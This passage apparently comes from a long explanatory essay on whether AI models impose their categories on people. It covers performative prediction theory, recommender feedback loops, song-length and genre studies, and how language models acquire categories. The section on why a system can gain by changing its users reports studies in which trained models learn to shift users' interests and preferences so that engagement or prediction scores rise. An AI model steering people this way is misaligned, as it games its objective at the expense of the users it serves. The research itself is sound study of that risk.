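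The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world* that nobody could live what we now consider an acceptable life without such abstractions, and that Scott admitted this only grudgingly. Farrell thinks Scott was much better at explaining what goes wrong than at proposing an alternative, and notes that most peasants don't want to go back to a peasant society either. Another political scientist, David Laitin, objected in a 1999 review that Scott had chosen his cases selectively. A reader who knows only the spruce and Soviet collective farms will overestimate how often standardisation ends badly.

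*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) points out that markets standardise too. Nineteenth-century Chicago traders, without needing a government order, sorted wheat into grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. This made a national market possible, and honest traders benefited. But the owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could mix good wheat with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. The farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how. Markets also helped standardise the forest, since foresters kept planting spruce largely because the first crop had been profitable.

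Many standards fail to take hold. The US Department of Defense runs a programme to agree common definitions because the armed services use such different terms, but the services still keep their own vocabularies. In Punjab, moneylenders got round the land law by having a member of a listed caste take on land for them. Professions also revise their own categories, as psychiatrists have done repeatedly.

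### How AI differs from a bureaucracy

Scott called the belief that experts could redesign society on scientific lines "high modernism". Farrell and Fourcade call the use of machine learning to organise social, economic and political life "high-tech modernism". *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, likewise groups AI with bureaucracies and markets, because all three depend on summaries that leave out most of the detail. The essay makes few predictions, but the history suggests some differences to look for.

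AI companies have far less power to coerce people than states do. Their categories matter because people find the product convenient, or because an employer, lender or government agency relies on it. When a government agency does, the state may use its power to enforce the model's categories. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, observes that Farrell and Fourcade's idea seems designed for advanced and fairly liberal economies, so it may understate this danger elsewhere.

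A category imposed with less coercion is not always easier to resist. Caste associations knew what officials called them and where to send a petition. Farrell and Fourcade contrast this kind of visible category with modern credit scoring. American lenders used to refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black, and anyone could see the pattern on a map. After the law forbade lenders to discriminate by group, they turned to individual scores, and some later models used signals as obscure as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. People refused a loan for that reason have no way to find one another, so they are unlikely to form an association.

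AI systems can also change much faster than censuses or forests. Indian officials took a census every ten years, and a German forester might not live to see his spruces felled. Companies can update the models behind advertisements and social media feeds cheaply and often, although large language models cost far more to train. A company can therefore withdraw a bad category quickly. But a model that is retrained often also learns sooner from behaviour it has already influenced, and behaviour from before that influence soon makes up only a small part of its recent data.

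Reach is another difference. German forestry took decades to spread through foreign forestry schools, whereas platforms such as YouTube serve billions of people with tens of thousands of employees. Wide reach also makes the effects harder to measure. Cassan could estimate the Punjab law's effects partly because neighbouring princely states did not have it. If people everywhere use the same few AI models, researchers will struggle to find a comparison group.

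AI's flexibility is the best reason to expect it to reshape practices less than the state does. A census form offers everyone the same boxes, whereas Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", and what people watch can move them between groups and might create a new one. Language models can handle requests in people's own words. When a system adjusts to people in these ways, they have less reason to adapt to it. Farrell and Shalizi suggest that language models could translate between the vocabularies of the American armed services, which would reduce the need for a common one. But an easy translation might hide real differences in how the services operate.

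Farrell and Shalizi also argue that statistical models achieve good average performance by handling unusual cases less well. A simple classifier applies the boundary it has learned even to a strange case that would lead a clerk to reconsider the rule. The Indian census officials reconsidered theirs when they began to print both names. A capable language model might suggest the same compromise, but the institution using it would have to let it propose changes to the form.

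## What does the mathematics of performative prediction show?

Computer scientists have worked out what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data from people it has already influenced, given assumptions about how those people respond. Their results are relevant to the third link, in which people's behaviour comes to confirm the categories, because they distinguish between two reasons a model might fit its data, that it has learned about people or that people have changed to suit it.

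### A forecast that comes true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy reliably, because people would act on any authoritative forecast and change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, gave a partial answer for prices, and Herbert Simon gave one for elections the same year. They showed that there is at least one forecast that will come true if published, as long as outcomes respond continuously to forecasts, meaning without sudden jumps.

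Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For every point that a published forecast exceeds 50, her share falls by a quarter of a point, because some supporters decide that she no longer needs them. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60 per cent, she will win 57.5 per cent. A forecast of 58 per cent will be exactly right, because it is eight points above 50 and so lowers her share by two points.

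Simon's general argument, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell it, can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting outcome from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve showing how the outcome responds to the forecast starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. In symbols, if R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows the forecast ŷ, and R is continuous, then some forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ).

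If all the candidate's supporters stay at home as soon as a forecast passes 55 per cent, the curve can jump over the diagonal, and there may be no correct forecast to publish. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating prediction.

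There may also be more than one forecast that would prove accurate once people acted on it. In Merton's story of the bank, a forecast that everyone will withdraw their money could come true, and so could a forecast that nobody will, although depositors would much prefer the second.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to machine-learning models, which use facts about each person to make separate predictions for many people. Their paper, *Performative Prediction*, founded and named the field.

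The symbol θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each data point z combines a person's features, such as income and past borrowing, with an outcome, such as whether the person repaid a loan. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that result from deploying the model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as the same whichever model is in use, which would make D(θ) constant.

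A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on one data point, and Risk(θ, D) is the average loss over the data D. A model's performative risk is its average loss on people who are responding to that same model:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own deployment produces. A developer can check stability by deploying the model, retraining on the resulting data and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to check, because it depends on how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

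The distinction did not matter in 1954, because a forecast that equals the outcome has no error to reduce. But a model that uses only a few facts about each person will always make some errors, so a stable model can be far from the best one.

### When retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if a developer keeps retraining and redeploying, the model converges to a unique stable point from any starting point, provided that

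ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε (epsilon) limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between two sets of data is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is the amount of data moved times how far it moves.

The other two symbols describe the loss. The loss must curve upwards like a bowl when plotted against the parameters, and γ (gamma) is its minimum curvature. β (beta) limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes.

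To see why the condition works, suppose two models are a distance d apart and each is retrained on the data it produced. Those data are at most εd apart, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βεd at any given point. Because each loss has a curvature of at least γ, their minima are at most βεd/γ apart. These minima are the retrained models, so each round of retraining multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, every round brings the models closer together, and they converge to the same model wherever they started.

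Retraining may never settle if people respond too strongly or too abruptly to predictions. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. They also used real credit records to simulate a bank whose borrowers changed features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these changes were hard for borrowers to make, and diverged when they were easy.

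### An office with two types of request

A model that has converged need not have become more accurate. Imagine an office that sorts every request into one of two types. Its model makes a single prediction, θ, the probability that a request is of type 1, and people see this before they file. They lean towards the suggestion, so the true share of type 1 requests becomes

m = 0.2 + 0.6θ

This would happen if six people in ten followed the suggestion and the other four ignored it and split evenly between the two types. The loss is the squared error, (y − θ)², where y is 1 for a type 1 request and 0 for a type 2 request. The share of type 1 requests in a batch is the prediction that minimizes this loss, so each retraining sets θ to the latest share.

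| Prediction θ | Error on the data used for training | Share of type 1 after deployment | Error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (starting point) | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.32 | 0.218 | 0.392 | 0.244 |
| 0.392 | 0.238 | 0.435 | 0.248 |
| 0.50 (limit) | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The theorem applies here, with ε = 0.6 and with γ and β both equal to 2. Each round closes four tenths of the remaining distance to 0.5. But every retraining leaves the error higher than the developer expected. The first should cut the error from 0.20 to 0.16, but people respond to the new suggestion and the error rises to 0.232.

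The performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 0.20 + 0.20θ − 0.20θ²

The model's error is highest, at 0.25, at the stable point, and lowest, at 0.20, when θ is 0 or 1. When θ is 0, the model suggests type 2 to everybody, and 80 per cent of requests are type 2. When θ is 1, 80 per cent are type 1. The model therefore predicts best when it makes people's requests more uniform, and its error is the same whichever type becomes more common.

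Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every stable model lies within a certain distance of every optimal one, and that this distance is small when people respond weakly to the model. In the office, the guaranteed distance is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee rules out very little.

If fewer than half of the people followed the suggestion, and the rest still split evenly, the stable point would have the lowest error of any point, but when more than half follow it, the stable point has the highest. Retraining converges to 0.5 in both cases, so the developer can't tell from convergence which case applies to this office.

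### Learning and steering

A developer can reduce performative risk in two ways. If a model θ replaces an earlier model φ (phi), then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on current data, and reducing it is learning. The part in square brackets is how much that error changes once people respond to the new model, and reducing that is steering.

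Suppose the office replaces the stable model, θ = 0.5, with one that always suggests type 2. On current data the new model's error is 0.50, twice that of the old one, so a developer who tested it only on past requests would reject it. After deployment, people move towards type 2 and the error falls to 0.20.

Ordinary retraining reduces only the first term. In this office it works against uniformity, because a developer who starts at either extreme will retrain back towards an even split. Steering requires someone to choose models by how they perform after release. A company can do this with A/B tests, in which it gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the more successful one. Moving away from 0.5 in either direction lowers the office's error, and moving further lowers it again, so a series of such tests could take the office to one extreme without anybody intending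 it. Which extreme might depend on the version the developer tried first.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) suggests that a video platform could make each video's popularity easier to predict by rewarding creators for making consistent videos. Evidence is needed to establish whether recommender systems have had such effects. The incentive to steer people this way may also be weaker than in the office example, because that example counts only prediction error, whereas a real office would also suffer if people chose a type that didn't suit their request.

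### Why a stable model's data cannot refute it

At the stable point, the model correctly predicts that half of all requests are type 1, and the developer would find the same thing after collecting ten million more. But the same records could come from offices where the model affects people very differently. People might ignore the model, and half of the requests would be type 1 anyway. They might lean towards its suggestion, as in the example. Or they might all copy it, so that the share of type 1 equals θ whatever θ is, and any other prediction would also have come true.

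As long as the model predicts 0.5, the records look identical in all these cases. They would differ only if the developer tried another prediction, and retraining never produces one. Like the lender's forecast in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the 0.5 prediction is also right on average but useless for telling one request from another.

A richer example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that retraining can strengthen a category even if nobody tries to steer the outcome. In it, a coin's bias depends on a feature and on the model's score. The feature can stand for membership of one of two groups. Suppose that if everyone received a score of 50 per cent, 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second would succeed at some task. Suppose also that scores are mildly self-fulfilling, so that a score ten points higher raises the chance of success by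 three points.

Retraining then settles at predicted success rates of about 64 and 36 per cent, which match the groups' actual rates. The gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to nearly 29. Group membership now predicts success better, so the model's error has fallen. An engineer who checks the model against these data will find it well calibrated, but cannot learn from them that the gap used to be smaller.

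This is a small example of the third link. The groups differed before anyone deployed the model, and deployment made the difference larger and the category more useful for prediction. If scores were instead self-negating to the same degree, for instance because a school gave extra help to pupils with low scores, the gap would shrink to about 15 points.

### What the basic theory leaves out

In the basic theory, D(θ) depends only on the model now in use, so deploying the same model always produces the same data. If the office spent ten years at θ = 1 and then went back to θ = 0.2, the share of type 1 requests would return to 0.32. Because the theory assumes that people change back when the model does, we can't use it to determine whether an earlier practice is hard to recover, which is the fourth link.

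It also leaves open how long people take to respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that traffic may settle within hours of a change in a navigation service, while loan applicants may take years to work out how a new model treats them. A developer who retrains in the meantime is using data from people who are still adapting.

A more serious limit for the question of categories is that the theory takes features and labels as given. The office example has two types of request because whoever set it up chose two. People can move between them but cannot develop a third, and a request that fits neither is still recorded as one or the other. A model could be both stable and optimal even if everyone who used the office needed a third type. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their framework does not adequately capture Hacking's looping effect. The mathematics can show how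 a category scheme gains support once in use, but not where it came from or whether people have begun to think in its terms.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* found no work that had collected a distribution map from the real world. To collect one, researchers would have to deploy many different models on real people, which could be expensive or unethical. Most experiments instead take a real or synthetic data set and invent a rule for how people respond to the model. Under one common rule, applicants know the model and make whatever changes bring the most benefit for the least effort. Under another, people the model rejects replace some of their features with those of randomly chosen people. The conclusions depend on which rule is closer to how people actually respond.

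### What later work adds

Gavin Brown and colleagues gave the theory a memory. In their version, the next round's data depend on the current data as well as on the model:

next data = Tr(θ, current data)

The transition map, Tr, can represent loan applicants who can change their finances only gradually. Brown and colleagues found conditions under which a population exposed to one model for long enough reaches the same final state wherever it started. Under those conditions, the population's dependence on its earlier state slows a return to the old practice but doesn't prevent it. Lock-in would therefore need something more, such as preferences that the model has changed.

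Much of the other research on detecting a model's influence concerns "outcome performativity", where a prediction changes a person's outcome but not their features. For example, a school's warning system might lead teachers to help a pupil without changing the past grades that the warning was based on. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that records each prediction and uses it as an extra input when estimating the outcome. This works if the predictions contain some randomness. It can fail if a fixed, smooth formula computes them from the same features, because the effect of the prediction then can't be separated from that of the features.

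*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) therefore proposes to test for outcome performativity by intervening on the predictions. This suits a stable model, because it supplies the variation that ordinary use does not. The paper first estimates how many cases such a test needs by assuming that predictions affect everyone equally. That would be doubtful for, say, confident and nervous writers who receive the same suggestion.

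Fybish and Susnjak review another approach, building models only on features that cause the outcome. Under certain conditions, such a model can be stable from the start and need no retraining. But developers often must infer causes from non-experimental data, so they may mistake a correlation for a cause. Fybish and Susnjak also describe a call to optimize models for the final goal, such as patients' recovery, rather than accurate prediction. In the office, that would remove the reward for uniformity.

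Companies often try a model on a few users before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) asked how far such a trial can be trusted when both the trial users and the wider population respond to the model. In the worst case, the trial users make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false, so a model that seemed to succeed in the trial fails after release.

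Rodemann and colleagues illustrated their results with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. They imagined an agency using a model to identify job seekers at high risk of long unemployment and sending them for training. The more people the agency sends, the weaker the guarantee that the model will work as well on everyone else. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning about it. Their figures are upper limits on the error, and actual errors may be much smaller. They also found that retraining on data the model has already distorted can strengthen the guarantee.

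A larger sample would not show a developer what people would have done without the model. Rodemann and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Li and colleagues, which covers the version of the theory without memory. It shows that as a sample grows, a model retrained on it comes closer to the model that retraining on the whole population would produce. But the whole population has also responded to the model, so more data would only bring the developer closer to the same stable point.

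### Measuring the power to steer

A company can steer people only as far as they respond to it. Hardt and colleagues call the extent of this response performative power, and define it as

P = the largest value, over the actions f open to the company, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)) over all users u

Here z(u) is a user's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the company took action f, and dist measures the difference. When the office is at its stable point, the strongest action would be to set θ to 0 or 1. Three requests in ten would then change type, so P is 0.3.

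A company's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering. A company with no such power can do no better than learn from the data it has. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. Two companies that offer perfect substitutes have none, because users who dislike one company's demands can go to the other.

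Competition may protect people less when companies' models share the same categories. If several models favour the same style of cover letter, as the evaluators in Pagan and colleagues' hiring audit largely did, applicants gain little by switching. Each company might seem to have little power when measured alone, because changing only its model would alter little, even if the companies together had a large effect. Users also have some power, because enough of them acting together can change what a model learns.

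The measure can be estimated with an experiment that changes what people see, without a theory of why they respond. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran such an experiment on web search in *An engine not a camera*, which takes its title from MacKenzie's book. Eighty-five volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results before they saw them. Over five months, the extension recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

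Google's top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when the extension moved it down by one. When it moved down two places, it lost more than half of its clicks. For searches where Google displayed a shopping box, a one-place drop and the presence of adverts and boxes together reduced its clicks by 66 per cent.

In every order tested, the first result got the most clicks on average. The researchers concluded that all these rankings were close to performatively stable. A company that ranked results by clicks could have started with any of them and found that the click data supported it. But Google's ranking also partly reflected relevance, because its top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did in that position.

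The researchers personally approached the volunteers, who may not be typical, although the European Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain. For the worry about AI, the design matters more than the sample, because the researchers assume that rearranging one search does not affect what a person does in the next. This assumption is reasonable for measuring clicks, and they kept the changes small so that it would hold, but it leaves out habits that people form over months.

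Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, measured a slower response, though they did not call it performative power. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effect. A platform can therefore sometimes change the opinions people report as well as what they click, though changing opinions is persuasion and need not change anyone's categories.

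## What have recommender systems done to what people make and choose?

Recommender systems choose which songs, videos or posts to show each person. Long before chatbots existed, they were learning from behaviour they had already influenced. Suppose a music service shows a listener twenty songs out of millions. She plays three, the service records those plays as evidence of her taste, and its engineers retrain the model on them. The new model ranks similar songs higher, so her next twenty are more alike than the last twenty. This gives her fewer chances to show that she likes anything else, and the next retraining reduces those chances further.

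In practice, people also find things for themselves. In *Playing to the Algorithm*, Schnidman (2026) found that about 14 per cent of plays in 100,000 Spotify listening sessions from 2018 came from algorithmic playlists or radio, while 46 per cent came from listeners' own collections. The recommender's feedback loop could still change what people choose and what musicians and publishers make.

### Simulated users

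Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked one item based on its appeal and its place in the list. Users preferred the second item to the first only if it was at least about 1.7 times as appealing.

The researchers paired each user with the one the system considered most similar, and measured how far the two had chosen the same items. They compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. When they trained a system only once, users became slightly more alike and then drifted back. When they retrained it every round, every system except a random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, without users benefiting any more from what they chose. The users who benefited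 least tended to be those whose choices had converged most.

Chaney and colleagues also point out that engineers often test a new recommender on records of what people chose from the old recommender's lists. The test therefore favours new systems that resemble the old one. This is a small example of the third link of the argument, and it happens without anybody's tastes changing.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) used a model in which tastes change too. Clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it and ignoring it lowers that interest, by an amount that varies between items. They simulated one user and 100 items, with five shown at each of 5,000 steps. Under four of the five recommenders, the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five items. With the fifth, which picked items at random,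 the user's interests still drifted, but much more slowly. A recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly narrowed them faster than two that had to learn them by trial and error. The best remedies were to keep showing some items at random and to keep adding new ones.

The result depends on users not getting bored. In Jiang and colleagues' own equations, interest in an item never grows without limit if it tends to return to a normal level. A listener who tires of a song after a month would behave like that, so we can't tell from the simulation how often real tastes narrow.

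### Why a system can gain by changing its users

A recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can increase its reward by steering users towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Such steering produces what Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. In a news service, inflammatory articles might drive moderate readers away, leaving an audience that is easier to predict, or they might change what the remaining readers want.

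A model trained only to predict the next click is not rewarded for making later clicks easier to predict. It may still change its users, but only by accident. Krueger and colleagues asked whether population-based training could lead a model to change its users in ways that make them easier to predict. This method trains several models at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. In one simple test, a model could make a bad prediction now to make its next task easier. Models with ordinary training almost never did this, but with population-based training and large populations, they often did, even though success was measured the same way in both cases.

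The team then simulated a news service. With population-based training, the models became accurate sooner, and the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. The researchers had built these responses into the simulated readers, so the experiment is evidence about training methods, not about people. They also tried moving each model between copies of the environment so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

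Rewarding a recommender for long-term engagement creates a more direct incentive to change users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied induced preference shifts, which are changes in what users want caused by the recommender's choices. They simulated users whose tastes could move around a circle. At some points on the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

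A recommender trained for long-term engagement drew users towards one of these points. It scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for a recommender that considered only the next choice. But when scored by users' original tastes, the same recommendations got −0.08 for the long-term system and 1.99 for the short-term one. Adding a penalty for shifting users' tastes cut the long-term system's engagement score to 5.28 and raised its score on their original tastes to 6.21.

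People's tastes change even without recommender systems, and a system designed to prevent this would be a bad one. Carroll and colleagues therefore also compared each system with a random recommender, as a rough guide to how tastes would have developed without the system's influence. They chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, and said that nobody had yet measured how common it is in practice.

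### What experiments on real users have found

Studies of real users conflict, partly because they measure different things. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, in which both the films recommended to users and the films they engaged with became less varied over time. Schnidman cites an analysis of iTunes users in which personalised recommendations introduced people to new artists and gave them more in common with each other. So each person's range can widen while people as a group become more alike.

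The largest experiments have measured political opinions. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users around the 2020 US election. For three months, some users had a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political knowledge. A companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

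Both experiments changed a feed that people had used for years, so they could have missed effects that had already happened and would not quickly reverse. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues gives some reason to think so. Turning the algorithm off had no effect comparable to turning it on, partly because users kept following the accounts they had found through it.

Studies of YouTube-style recommendations also suggest small effects. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used automated accounts that first copied real users' viewing. Some then kept copying the user, while others followed only the recommendations. On average, the second group watched less partisan material, especially if they had copied heavy partisan viewers. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems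 has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted recommendations on a site resembling YouTube and found limited effects on their policy views.

Reranking a feed can still change how people feel about the opposing party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). Users' feelings towards the opposing party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale.

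These results all concern persuasion, and none of the experiments would have detected a change in what viewers count as news. There is much better evidence that recommendations affect what people choose at the time, such as the Netflix estimates by Zielnicki and colleagues, but there is little evidence either way on whether years of recommendations change what people want.

### Shorter songs

A musician whose songs don't fit the recommender loses income, so musicians have a stronger reason to adapt than listeners do. The best-known sign of adaptation is that hit songs have become shorter. Hypebot's *Songs Are Getting Shorter and Streaming Is To Blame* reports a Quartz analysis in which the average length of songs on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, fell from 3 minutes 50 seconds in 2013 to about 3 minutes 30 seconds in 2018.

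Streaming gives musicians two reasons to shorten songs. The first is that Spotify pays for any play longer than 30 seconds, whatever the song's length. *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms* (2024) points out that someone with twelve minutes to spare may therefore earn an artist more by playing four three-minute songs than three four-minute ones. This would be true even if Spotify had no recommender. The second reason is the only one that involves people adapting to a model. Spotify's recommender reportedly favours songs that people play to the end, and people are more likely to finish short ones.

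Schnidman tried to separate the recommender's effect on song length from other causes. Across Hot 100 songs since 1940, the arrival of streaming is associated with a fall of about 12 seconds, and the arrival of Spotify's recommender with a further 24. But in the same analysis, paid downloads are associated with a fall of about 21 seconds, and the early iTunes store had no recommender. Listeners' tastes don't seem to explain the trend, because they moved very slightly towards longer songs between 2017 and 2021.

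Schnidman then built an economic model of 749 songs that came out in 2018 and reached Spotify's Top 200. In the model, a record label releases a song if it expects the income to cover the cost. If Spotify had recommended songs at random, 248 of them would have lost money. Dropping those songs would raise the average length from about 207 seconds to 210, an increase of only about 3 seconds. The paper's headline claim is that songs would be 8 seconds longer without the recommender, but 8 seconds is the difference between the average for the remaining songs (210 seconds) and the average for the loss-making ones (202 seconds).

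Even this small figure is uncertain. An earlier version, Schnidman's dissertation *Music Ex Machina*, put the effect at 33 seconds. Schnidman also has no direct record of which songs the recommender favours and infers this from which songs people finish. On the other hand, labels in the model can only release a song or hold it back, not ask for a shorter version, so the model leaves out the kind of adaptation that matters most here.

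In the model, the recommender also had some benefits. The songs that would have lost money under random recommendations were much slower, at 94 beats a minute against 140, so personalised recommendations seem to have kept slower music commercially viable. Listeners were about 2 per cent better off than with random recommendations and about 5 per cent better off than with recommendations based only on popularity.

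Introductions have shortened far more than songs have. Hubert Léveillé Gauvin's *Drawing listener attention in popular music* (2018) covers 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015. The average time before the vocals began fell from about 23 seconds to about 5, according to SBS's *How music streaming is changing the sound and style of pop songs*. Streaming gives songwriters a good reason to start quickly, since listeners skip a quarter of all streamed songs within five seconds, according to *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (2019). Justin Kalifowitz, a music-rights manager quoted in The Economist's *The economics of streaming is changing pop songs*, says songwriters have responded by starting their songs faster.

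But Spotify reached the United States only in 2011, after most of the period Léveillé Gauvin studied. He also compared 60 popular songs from 2015 with 60 less popular songs by the same artists, and the popular ones scored no higher on his measures of attention-grabbing. Streaming may have continued a trend that radio and the CD player's skip button had already started.

### Music made for a playlist

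The worry about AI concerns categories rather than quantities such as song length. A closer example is "hyperpop", a name for loud, distorted and deliberately artificial pop. Michigan Public (2025) says the sound has no single origin but the buzzword began with a playlist. According to Artdaily's *How Hyperpop, a small Spotify playlist, grew into a big deal*, Spotify's editors noticed the attention the duo 100 gecs was getting and looked for similar artists. They found the name in data collected by Glenn McDonald, a Spotify employee who sorted emerging sounds into "microgenres".

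The playlist appeared in August 2019. Honi Soit, a student newspaper, notes that Google searches for "hyperpop" first rose that month. The playlist had only about 120,000 subscribers when Vice's *This is hyperpop* described it as the main force "codifying" the genre and the main way its artists launched careers. Apple then started a rival playlist called "glitchcore".

One musician told KQED that official playlists bring in so many streams that artists compete over who created a genre, and that hyperpop never got to develop on its own. Others rejected the label. Dazed's *The rise and fall of hyperpop* quotes a press release describing the 18-year-old musician midwxst as "definitely not boxed into the hyperpop sound". This resembles one of Hacking's looping effects, with a classification, experts, an institution and people who resist. The music came before the playlist, though, and people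 chose both the name and the songs. Nobody seems to have measured whether the recordings became more alike after August 2019.

Liz Pelly's book *Mood Machine* (2025) describes a more direct case, in which musicians made tracks to fit an existing category. Spotify has many playlists for moods and activities, such as sleeping or concentrating. Pelly reports that Spotify filled some of them largely with cheap tracks from production companies, under a programme called "Perfect Fit Content". Musicians who made these tracks told her that they recorded many in a session and that the usual feedback was to play more simply. When someone plays a "deep focus" playlist all afternoon, the play count seems to show demand for that kind of music, although she may hardly have been listening.

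Listeners and artists can also try to influence the recommender. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) proposes ways for users to coordinate their behaviour so that a streaming service recommends more emerging artists.

### Publishers and parties

A political party and a publisher have described similar pressure from Facebook, which changed its ranking in 2018 to favour posts that drew comments and shares. According to internal Facebook documents published by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, a Polish party told the company that the change had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and put pressure on his staff to make bad content. Both organisations had an interest in blaming Facebook, and the party might have become more negative anyway. But the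 party gave figures for before and after the change and named it as the cause, which most of the evidence from musicians does not do.

### Which half of the loop has better support

The evidence is better for producers than for consumers. Musicians and publishers say they changed their work to suit a platform, and they had a financial reason to. Trends in their work are mostly consistent with this. The evidence on how much they adapt is weaker. The one attempt to isolate a recommender's effect on song length estimated it at a few seconds. Producers are often adapting to a payment rule or a human editor as well as to a recommender.

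Recommendations clearly affect what people choose in the moment, but researchers have seldom shown that they change lasting tastes, and most large experiments on opinions have found little effect. But the feedback loop might not require tastes to change. Chaney and colleagues note that producers who respond to consumption data could change what everyone has to choose from. If songwriters shorten their introductions, a listener who still prefers long ones will find fewer of them to play, and her listening history will look like that of someone who prefers short ones. An experiment that switches off the recommender for half of its users would miss this effect, because both halves would be choosing from the same songs.

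## Do AI models have categories of their own to impose?

Spotify's editors took the name "hyperpop" from data about music that people were already making. Language models also get most of their categories from people, because they learn from human writing. This is a reason to doubt the argument's first premise, that a model's categories differ from those of its users.

### Where the categories come from

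A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. To do this well, it has to learn the distinctions that writers make, including some that only a few use. The result is called a base model. People who write a lot in widely used languages contribute far more to it than people who write little.

Developers then turn the base model into a useful assistant in a stage called post-training. In one common method, people compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which ones they will prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to score well with the reward model. Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ontologies in Design* that raters usually choose from a limited set of answers. If every answer treats depression as one person's illness, raters cannot choose one that treats it as a problem of a family or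 village.

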